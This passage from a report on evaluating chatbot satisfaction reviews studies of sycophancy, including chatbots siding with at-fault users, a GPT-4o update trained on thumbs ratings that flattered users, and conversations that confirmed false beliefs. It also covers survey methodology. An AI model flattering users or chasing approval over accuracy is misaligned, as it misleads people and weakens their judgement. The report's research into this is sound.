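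### Practice scores and exams

A user can also succeed at the immediate task and be worse off later. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). The trial ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms and included four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

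Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same language model, GPT-4, but had instructions designed to protect learning. A control group had neither. The researchers then tested everyone without the chatbots.

| Group | Practice score compared with the control group | Later exam score compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
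| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Most of the harm avoided |

These figures come from the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. According to the researchers, pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice and so did worse on their own.

A school that judged the chatbots by practice scores would have been right to prefer GPT Tutor to GPT Base, because students who used GPT Tutor also did better on the exam. But it would have been wrong to conclude that GPT Base was better than no chatbot. Comparing two chatbots can't show whether users of either one do worse than people without a chatbot. The medical study described earlier needed a control group for the same reason.

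The trial mainly compares two measures of achievement, so it isn't direct evidence about satisfaction, and it covers one school and a model from 2023. But ratings collected during practice could mislead in the same way, because pupils find out what they can do alone only when the chatbot is gone. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as adding to the evidence that students are using AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

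### Flattery in personal conflicts

The most direct experiments on ratings and outcomes concern sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it was by giving eleven language models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

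The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people chose a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

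| Effect of the flattering chatbot | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, with the reply's source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

In the second experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the reply. This made no detectable difference to either result.

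People nevertheless preferred the flattering chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers the first and last of these experiments, reports that people rated the quality of its replies 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted it more, both as a capable adviser and as a moral one. A developer who compared the chatbots on satisfaction, trust and motivation to return would therefore have chosen the one that made people less willing to apologise.

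How bad this is depends on whether the participants should have apologised. In the imagined conflicts, outsiders had judged them to be in the wrong. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous situations. Someone who decides not to apologise for a reasonable decision isn't worse off. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

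The live experiment compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in users' willingness to apologise may therefore have arisen because the critical chatbot raised it, rather than because the flattering one lowered it. Users may also have preferred the flattering chatbot partly because they disliked being condemned.

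But the experiment does show that users' impressions of the advice are a poor guide to its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the chatbots at random, so both groups should have brought a similar mix of conflicts. The chatbots gave opposite verdicts, yet participants described the flattering one as objective, fair or honest about as often as they did the critical one.

### Flattery compared with neutral advice

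*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of the hostile comparison by including a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing with the user. In the paper's longest study, 1,364 people were split between a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one and no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

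Users of the flattering chatbot felt more understood than users of the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more determined to follow the advice. In a separate study with 391 people, however, the flattering chatbot scored no higher on practical advice or new perspectives. The higher ratings seem to have come from emotional support.

After three weeks, the flattered users were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). The difference is small. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattered group about 56% of the time. The researchers had preregistered this measure only as exploratory, and the figures compare flattery with neutral advice, not with using no chatbot. The researchers detected no difference in how much time people spent with others.

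The chatbot that people rated more helpful left them slightly less content with the people around them. The researchers suggest that being understood so easily by a chatbot makes human conversation seem worse by comparison. Users of the flattering chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomly assigned which chatbot people used but not how well understood they felt.

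In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether flattery made people think worse of the other person in a conflict. Compared with neutral advice, it did not increase blame or make people less willing to see the other side. This is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effects that Cheng and colleagues found, although their study measured willingness to apologise, which can fall without any increase in blame.

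When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third that an even split would have given it. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice.

Flattery doesn't always win extra approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people chatbots to use for everyday tasks, including writing. One chatbot was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to flatter to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. On a standard test, the chatbot told to be accurate agreed with users' stated opinions 54.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the chatbot without special instructions and 89.5% for the more flattering of the other two.

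Participants found the accurate chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But they did not rate the flattering chatbots significantly higher than the one without instructions, perhaps because it already agreed with them most of the time. Developers may therefore gain little approval by making an agreeable chatbot more flattering, and may lose some by making a chatbot more accurate.

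The quality of the finished writing did not differ significantly between the groups, although their ratings differed. A company that looked only at satisfaction would have concluded that the accurate chatbot was a worse writing assistant.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update had done well with users in tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

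OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs ratings can favour agreeable replies. The update also changed other things, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's account therefore doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the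 thumbs ratings.

The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results were good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response.

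The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended and had changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

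OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when users' ratings were good, that it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and that some updates would go to volunteers first. OpenAI's account came too early to show whether these measures worked. Sycophancy remained a problem elsewhere in the industry. In May 2026, Willison quoted figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

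In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help when users discover a mistake later, as the airline customer does at the airport, but it may do little about flattery. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated the flattering chatbot as more helpful throughout the three weeks and felt increasingly understood by it. Asking about their lives outside the chat exposed the problem, which waiting longer to ask for ratings would not have done.

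### Approval and loss of autonomy

Ratings from everyday use suggest the same thing, although they can't establish cause. In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could weaken people's control over their own lives. These included conversations in which Claude confirmed a false belief, decided for the user what was morally right, or wrote a message to a partner that the user sent unchanged.

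A language model classified 1.5 million conversations. The most common kind of severe case, which risked giving the user a distorted view of reality, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300, according to Anthropic's summary.

The researchers then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of risk, moderate and severe cases had a higher share of thumbs up than rated interactions overall. The pattern held across subjects, so a tendency to give more thumbs up when talking about relationships doesn't fully explain it.

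This doesn't prove that users liked the risky behaviour itself. Each thumb rating applied to a whole conversation, which could have contained plenty of good advice, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

In some conversations there were signs that the risk had become real. Approval was below average where users had apparently acted against their own values or judgement, for instance by sending a message written by Claude and regretting it. The method partly explains this, because the classifier often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, so unhappy users were bound to be common among them. The low approval is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that users give lower ratings once they see bad results.

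Users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave more thumbs up than average, and most expressed no regret. Someone who believes a chatbot has uncovered a conspiracy against them has good reason to be grateful to it, so the error can't be detected from their rating.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would make the problem worse. They used a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people will prefer. Developers use such models to score a chatbot's replies during training. This one was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 invented conversations designed to tempt the chatbot, they generated 32 replies and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger sets of them.

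Choosing replies more strictly by predicted preferences barely raised or lowered the share that were disempowering. Optimising for these predictions therefore doesn't have to make a chatbot more disempowering, even if users' ratings tend to favour such replies.

### The case for trusting users

One objection is that satisfaction matters in itself. People who talk to a chatbot for comfort want to feel better, and the flattered users in the three-week study did feel better after their conversations. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined how people reacted to flattery from ChatGPT. Some users credited its validation with real improvements in their mental health and lives. Others complained that praise for everything made its feedback meaningless or encouraged people to cut themselves off from friends who disagreed.

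When a chatbot is meant to comfort people, their ratings of how they feel measure that goal directly. But chats that leave users feeling good can also do harm elsewhere, such as by making them less satisfied with their friends. A developer has to measure both effects before deciding whether users are better off.

Users also usually know their own goals better than a researcher does. A person who has decided to leave a bad relationship may be right to reject advice about repairing it, but would score badly on the scale that Cheng and colleagues used. Sharma and colleagues similarly don't count deferring to a chatbot as harmful by itself. People can reasonably hand over decisions they don't care about.

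But users who know their goal may not know whether they have reached it. A pupil who wants to pass an exam may have no idea, after an easy practice session, that the exam will go badly. Hornbæk and Law found six software studies that compared how well people thought they had done with how well they had actually done. The correlation averaged 0.22 but ranged from −0.23 to 0.80, so how accurately people judge their own success may vary greatly between tasks.

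Ratings are most trustworthy when they cover one task and users can see the result before rating it. For example, users can read a paragraph that a chatbot has shortened, or test a spreadsheet formula it has helped them with. Ratings are least trustworthy when the result comes later, when users lack the knowledge to check it, or when the chatbot has changed the beliefs they would use to judge it. Asking users again after a week solves the first of these problems but not the other two.

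The evidence is also uneven across settings. The experiments on flattery mostly involved American adults discussing personal matters, and the learning trial covered mathematics at one school. The smoking studies described earlier suggest that motivation scores help predict who will try to quit, but it is much less clear from them whether a chatbot that raises those scores helps anyone succeed in quitting. In customer service, the studies that directly compared ratings with company records used simulated customers or people playing a role.

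An airline could get better evidence by randomly assigning its customers to two versions of its chatbot, collecting ratings as usual, and checking a week later how many had the flight they wanted. If the better-rated version also did better on bookings over several updates, the airline would have some reason to rely on ratings for the next one. It would still need to check bookings from time to time, because each update chosen for its ratings could weaken the link between ratings and bookings.

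## Why there is no accepted measure and results are hard to compare

An airline can compare two versions of its own chatbot by asking customers the same questions about both. Comparing the results with those of another company or a published study is much harder, because researchers seldom measure the same quality in the same way. Researchers have complained about this since at least 2018, and there is still no generally accepted measure.

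### What the reviews counted

The most detailed count is in Katie Seaborn's *ChatGPT and U(X)*, a review of 58 reports on how people experience ChatGPT. The reports covered 64 studies with 15,759 participants and measured 143 variables, such as trust, enjoyment and ease of use.

| How researchers measured the variables | Variables | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By asking users | 131 | 92% |
| With a new instrument | 70 | 49% |
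| With an existing instrument | 51 | 36% |
| With a modified instrument | 20 | 14% |
| With a validated instrument | 37 | 26% |
| With an instrument that lacked validation | 59 | 41% |
| Without stating whether the instrument had validation | 47 | 33% |

Researchers wrote new questions about as often as they used or adapted someone else's. Seaborn refers to a 74% "validity gap", but this includes instruments whose validation the researchers didn't mention, so the true share without validation is between 41% and 74%. Researchers checked reliability for only 39% of the variables. The answer scales also varied, with seven points for 38% of the variables and five for 34%.

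In 21 of the 58 reports (36%), the researchers did not name the version of ChatGPT. In 55, they did not say whether people had used the free or paid service.

Seaborn worked alone and searched for published papers in English or Japanese that mentioned ChatGPT and a term such as "user experience". The search could have missed studies of satisfaction that used other terms. But *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of chatbots that recommend things to users, also found that reliance on users' answers was common, occurring in 21 of 23 studies. Twelve of the studies also logged behaviour, such as how often users accepted a recommendation.

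Chatbot evaluation was no more standardized before ChatGPT. In their 2020 review of 65 studies of health chatbots, Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues found 27 technical metrics and no standard method. Of the 37 studies that measured usability, 24 relied on a single question and only nine used a specific questionnaire such as the System Usability Scale (SUS). *Trends & Methods in Chatbot Evaluation* (2020) found that research groups set their own standards or borrowed ideas from one another. It also found growing interest in efficiency, which it linked to businesses' use of chatbots for particular tasks.

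### Why the measures differ

Some of the variety in measures is sensible because chatbots have different purposes, but purpose can't explain all of it. Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues argue that many basic qualities should matter for more than a few health chatbots. Yet only 14 of the 65 studies they reviewed measured whether people could understand the replies, 11 measured response speed, and 10 measured empathy.

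Researchers also use the same name for different constructs. *VChatter* (2025), which tests chatbots that simulate stressful social situations for people with social anxiety, defines "user experience" as usefulness, ease of use and intention to keep using the system. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025), a study of chatbots that gather information from clients, uses the term for scores on the User Experience Questionnaire, which covers both practical qualities and pleasure. A useful but dull chatbot could score well under the definition in *VChatter* and badly on the questions about pleasure. Averaging the two scores would mix different qualities.

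One construct can also have several names. Lumbantoruan, Sinaga and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Institutional Information Chatbot Responses Using a Preliminary Human-Scored Analytic Rubric*, started from 37 criteria in earlier research. They concluded that "coherence", "conversational flow" and "context awareness" all describe a conversation that moves smoothly and logically from one turn to the next. But their list of 15 criteria includes conversational flow and context awareness separately, with three questions for each.

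The researchers tested their questions on 75 students at one institution and did no factor analysis, which might have shown whether the two criteria belong together. Cronbach's alpha was 0.699. If that figure covers all 42 questions, the average correlation between them is only about 0.05, which is weak support for adding up the scores. The researchers describe the instrument as preliminary.

Even researchers who start from the same questionnaire often change it, as the two shortened versions of BUS-11 described earlier show. *Talk2X* also used a seven-point scale instead of the original five-point one. The researchers say the statements they left out did not apply, partly because some of the scale is about comparing chatbots. But none of the statements asks for a comparison, and one they left out, on whether the replies were easy to understand, would suit almost any chatbot. All five statements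 used in *Talk2X* are among the eight in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, so readers could compare the two chatbots on those five if both teams published the answers to each statement.

Researchers' incentives probably matter too, although there is little direct evidence. A team that uses a standard questionnaire has to use participants' time on questions that may not fit its chatbot, while the benefit of comparable scores goes mostly to whoever reviews the field later. Writing a few new questions is easy if nobody insists on validation. Many teams couldn't validate a questionnaire properly anyway. Of the 61 health studies that reported a sample size, 38 had 50 participants or fewer, which is too few for a dependable factor analysis of a long questionnaire.

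The chatbots also change between studies. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, which tested advice on vitamin D deficiency in children, notes that one chatbot name may refer to different models at different times. Seaborn describes a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 needed special prompts to keep the conversation flowing in the same way. If a study reports a satisfaction score for "ChatGPT" without a version or date, readers can't tell which model was rated.

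### Comparing 4.1 out of 5 with 5.6 out of 7

Suppose one study reports an average satisfaction of 4.1 out of 5 and another reports 5.6 out of 7. The simplest way to compare them is to convert both to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (average − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

This gives 77.5 for the 4.1 and 76.7 for the 5.6, so the two chatbots look equally good.

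The conversion makes the ends of the scales match, but not necessarily the answers in between. "Agree" is usually 4 on a five-point scale, which becomes 75. On a seven-point scale it is usually 6, which becomes 83. If everyone in both studies answered "Agree", the scores would differ by eight points only because the scales have different numbers of options.

Rescaling also can't remove differences in how the researchers got their scores. Imagine that these were the details:

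| | Study with 4.1 out of 5 | Study with 5.6 out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Five statements about clarity and accuracy | One question about overall satisfaction |
| Task | Moving a booking | Finding the luggage allowance |
| Users | Customers with real bookings | Paid students |
| Expectations | Most expected a useless menu | Most used a language model every day |
| Date | 2022 | 2026 |

Either chatbot could be better. Moving a booking is harder than finding a luggage allowance, so the 4.1 may be more impressive. But customers who expected a useless menu may have been easy to please.

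An analyst can correct for some differences between two studies. If both recorded people's ages and included enough people of each age, the analyst could weight the answers so that the age mixes matched. Weighting wouldn't correct for a difference in tasks, because each chatbot did only one task. The analyst would need new data, for example from similar users who gave both tasks to both chatbots.

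Converting one questionnaire into another takes data from people who answered both. The *Talk2X* researchers converted UMUX-LITE scores into estimated SUS scores, which came to 70.8 for their chatbot and 58.8 for the ordinary website. The usual formula, with UMUX-LITE scored from 0 to 100, is

estimated SUS = 22.9 + 0.65 × UMUX-LITE

If the researchers used this formula, the 12-point gap was about 18 points on UMUX-LITE itself. Comparing the 12-point gap with an unconverted gap in another study would therefore understate the chatbot's advantage. The formula also produces scores only between 22.9 and 87.9, although SUS runs from 0 to 100. It may be less accurate for chatbots than for the kinds of software researchers used to develop it.

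### Standardised effects

When researchers combine many studies in a meta-analysis, they usually compare groups within each study instead of comparing averages between studies. They divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary:

standardised effect = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Suppose both studies in the example also tested an older chatbot. In one, the new chatbot raised satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.1, with a standard deviation of 0.8. In the other, it raised satisfaction from 5.0 to 5.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Dividing each gain by its standard deviation gives an effect of 0.5 in both studies. Hedges' g, which many meta-analyses report, is the same figure with a correction for small samples.

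This removes the units. It also reduces the influence of the questions and of users' expectations, because both groups in a study answer the same questions and should have similar expectations. But the result still depends on how bad the older chatbot was and on who took part. If the participants in the seven-point study had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the same rise of 0.6 points would have been an effect of 0.75.

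In *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined 56 effects from 42 studies with 6,059 participants. Each study compared students who learned with generative AI, often a chatbot, with students who learned similar content without it. The average effect size (g) was 0.764. If motivation scores follow a bell curve, the average student with generative AI was more motivated than about 78% of the students without it.

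### How much studies disagree

Studies of the same question get different results partly by chance, because each tests a limited number of people. To find out whether they disagree more than chance would explain, analysts calculate a quantity called Q. It adds up the squared distances between the studies' effects and their average, giving more weight to precise studies. If every study had the same true effect, Q would be close to the number of effects, k, minus one. I-squared is the share of Q above that level:

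I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Across the 56 effects that Fang and colleagues analyzed, about 94% of the variation in results came from real differences between studies rather than chance (I-squared, based on a Q of 866).

A prediction interval shows the size of those differences better than I-squared does, because it estimates where the true effect would fall in a new study of the same general kind. I-squared can be high even when the differences are trivial if the studies are very large, because chance then plays little part. Here the prediction interval ran from −0.689 to 2.217, from a considerable loss of motivation to an enormous gain. If true effects follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, about one in seven would be negative. A school that saw only the average, or its confidence interval of 0.566 to 0.962, would get a much more favourable impression.

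Fang and colleagues suggest that differences in instruments and definitions may have contributed to the disagreement. They compared studies by nine other features, including the subject and the type of device, but not by questionnaire. Their results still hint that the questionnaire matters. The average effect was 0.549 for intrinsic motivation and 0.382 for extrinsic motivation, both well below the overall average of 0.764. The overall average also includes general motivation scores, so those probably produced larger effects.

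Whether a meta-analysis includes a result can also depend on the name of the measure. Fang and colleagues define motivation as including interest and enjoyment, but they excluded studies that measured interest without a separate motivation score. The same statements could therefore be included if a study labelled them "intrinsic motivation" but excluded if it labelled them "interest". *The Impact of AI-Assisted Learning on the Agency of Foreign Language Learners*, another meta-analysis, treats enjoyment and motivation as separate outcomes.

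Studies disagree widely about achievement as well as about feelings reported in questionnaires. Dizon and Prudente (2025) combined 26 studies of chatbots and achievement in science and found an I-squared of almost 97%. *A Meta-Review of AI-Powered Chatbots and Their Impact on Learning Outcomes*, which combined 12 meta-analyses, found less disagreement about affective learning (students' feelings and attitudes) than about cognitive learning.

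| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Average effect | I-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Motivation to learn | g = 0.764 | 93.7% |
| *The Impact of AI-Assisted Learning on the Agency of Foreign Language Learners* | Motivation | r = 0.540 | 97.7% |
| *The Impact of AI-Assisted Learning on the Agency of Foreign Language Learners* | Enjoyment | r = 0.392 | 97.3% |
| Dizon and Prudente | Achievement in science | g = 0.610 | 96.6% |
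| *A Meta-Review of AI-Powered Chatbots and Their Impact on Learning Outcomes* | Affective learning | g = 0.61 | 76.4% |
| *A Meta-Review of AI-Powered Chatbots and Their Impact on Learning Outcomes* | Cognitive learning | g = 0.67 | 84.2% |

A common motivation questionnaire would therefore probably not make the studies agree, since teaching methods, subjects and comparison groups would still differ. It would remove one possible explanation and make the others easier to examine. (The r values in the table are correlations and not directly comparable with g. An r of 0.540 from two equal groups would correspond to a g of about 1.28.)

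### Measurement invariance

Tests of measurement invariance check whether equally satisfied people give the same answers whichever group they belong to. They model the answer to each item as

answer = starting level + loading × satisfaction + random error

Suppose true satisfaction runs from 1 to 5. For English speakers, an item has a starting level of 0.8 and a loading of 0.8. The German translation has the same loading, but it sounds stronger, so people agree with it less readily and its starting level is 0.3. Among people with a satisfaction of 4, English speakers will give an average answer of 4.0 and German speakers 3.5. The airline would wrongly conclude that German speakers like its chatbot less. It could still compare its old and new chatbots among German speakers, because the translation lowers both scores by the same half-point.

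A difference in loadings would distort that comparison too. Suppose the loading is 0.8 for younger customers but 0.4 for older ones, and a new chatbot raises everyone's satisfaction by one point. Younger customers' answers will rise by 0.8 and older customers' by 0.4, so the chatbot will seem to have raised older customers' satisfaction half as much.

Researchers test for these problems with confirmatory factor analysis. They add one requirement at a time and see whether the model fits the answers much worse:

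| What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|
| Which items belong to which factor | Whether the groups divide satisfaction into the same parts |
| The loadings as well | How much satisfaction changes, and how it relates to other measures |
| The starting levels as well | Average satisfaction |

If one item fails, researchers can let it differ between groups and base the comparison on the rest. This is harder with a two-item questionnaire such as UMUX-LITE, because only one item would remain.

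In the BUS-11 validation study described earlier, different starting levels in the translated UMUX-LITE items would explain the lower Dutch and German scores. The similar BUS-15 averages could also be misleading, because German speakers could be more satisfied than English speakers but more reluctant to agree with statements, and the two differences could cancel out. Older participants, who gave slightly lower BUS-11 ratings, may have liked the chatbots less or understood the statements differently.

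The same problem could affect the comparison between groups in the meta-analysis by Fang and colleagues, who found an average effect of 0.886 among university students and 0.311 among primary school students. They did not test for invariance. Each study compared similar students with one another, so differences between the two groups in starting levels would cancel out, but differences in loadings or reliability would not.

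However, poor reliability alone probably does not explain the difference. Even if the university students' answers had been perfectly reliable, the primary pupils' reliability would have to be as low as about 0.12 to shrink the same true effect from 0.886 to 0.311. Only four effects came from primary schools, and the studies may also have differed in subject, teaching or device.

### Proposed remedies

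The most direct remedy is for everyone to use the same measures. Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues suggest SUS for usability and the number of conversational turns per session for social engagement. They also cite research suggesting that conventional usability methods may be less accurate for health chatbots. SUS is free but has no items about conversation. Counting turns is objective, but a high count is a good sign for some chatbots and a bad one for others.

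A less demanding remedy is for researchers to report a small common set of outcomes and add whatever else they need. Medical researchers already have "core outcome sets", lists of results that every trial of treatments for a particular condition should report. A set for customer-service chatbots might contain the two UMUX-LITE items, a question about whether customers got what they came for, and a check of the company's records.

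*Talk2X* shows that asking shared questions needn't take much of participants' time. The chatbot and website groups both answered UMUX-LITE and only two other shared questions. The rest applied only to the system each group had used. The researchers also checked the answers people found, which were correct 88% of the time with the chatbot and 69% with the website. Another team could reuse the shared questions for a very different chatbot, but it would need similar tasks and users to compare the scores. So few questions would also reveal little about what to improve.

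International standards haven't produced a common measure. ISO defines satisfaction but prescribes no questionnaire. The International Telecommunication Union's Recommendation P.851, from 2003, gives guidance on experiments and questionnaires for telephone services that people talk to, but researchers who follow it can still ask different questions.

Reporting rules let researchers keep their own measures but require them to describe what they did. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025), by the CHART Collaborative, presents CHART, a checklist of 12 items divided into 39 subitems for studies of how well chatbots give health advice or summarise medical evidence. The group first reviewed 137 such studies and found that most gave too little information to identify the model. Fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions.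 A total of 531 people, including doctors, journal editors and patients, then rated possible items, and a panel of 48 agreed on the final list.

Under CHART, researchers should give the model's name, version, and date of release or last update, and describe how they developed their prompts. If researchers studying ChatGPT did the same, they would report the version details that Seaborn found missing. But CHART mainly concerns the chatbot's output. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* followed the checklist without enrolling any patients. Its researchers say the results describe what the chatbots produced during a particular period and are not evidence about patients' outcomes.

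A similar checklist for user studies would have to cover the exact wording of every question, the answer scale, the tasks, the spread of the scores, and how researchers recruited participants. It could also cover which chatbots the participants had used before, since that affects their expectations. These details wouldn't make two scores comparable, but they would help readers judge whether a comparison was reasonable.

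### One common measure or several

A common measure would be especially useful for small studies. A trial with 50 people can easily miss a real difference, but combining ten such trials is much simpler when they all use the same questions. A common measure would also help researchers track progress over several years, if they allowed for users' rising expectations.

A common measure would also make it harder to report only flattering results. Suppose a new chatbot is no better or worse than the old one, and a team compares them on ten unrelated measures. There is about a 40% chance that at least one measure would show a statistically significant difference. If all teams had to report the same main measure, they couldn't choose one after seeing the results.

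The main argument for keeping measures specific is that a question general enough for every chatbot is too vague to help improve any of them. "I was satisfied" applies to both a companion and a booking assistant, but neither developer could learn from a low score what to fix. A single widely used score would also give developers a strong reason to raise it by making chatbots more pleasant, with the risks described in the previous section. And a fixed questionnaire can become outdated, since one written for scripted chatbots may have no question about whether a chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

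Seaborn calls for standard instruments but also expects researchers to keep using specific measures for particular users, settings and aims. Researchers can do both if they share a few questions across studies and choose the rest themselves. A common measure makes most sense for chatbots that do the same job. Two airlines' chatbots, for example, have similar customers and tasks, and both airlines could check their booking records to see whether customers got what they came for. A single score for companion chatbots and booking assistants would be much less useful, since few people have to choose between them.

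General assistants are the hardest to compare, because their overall score depends on what people use them for. Suppose an assistant's satisfaction score is 90 for drafting letters and 60 for tax questions. If letters make up 80% of its conversations, the overall score is 84. If their share falls to 50%, the score drops to 75, even though the assistant is still just as good at both tasks. Evaluators would have to report scores for each kind of task separately, even if they used the same survey questions for all tasks.
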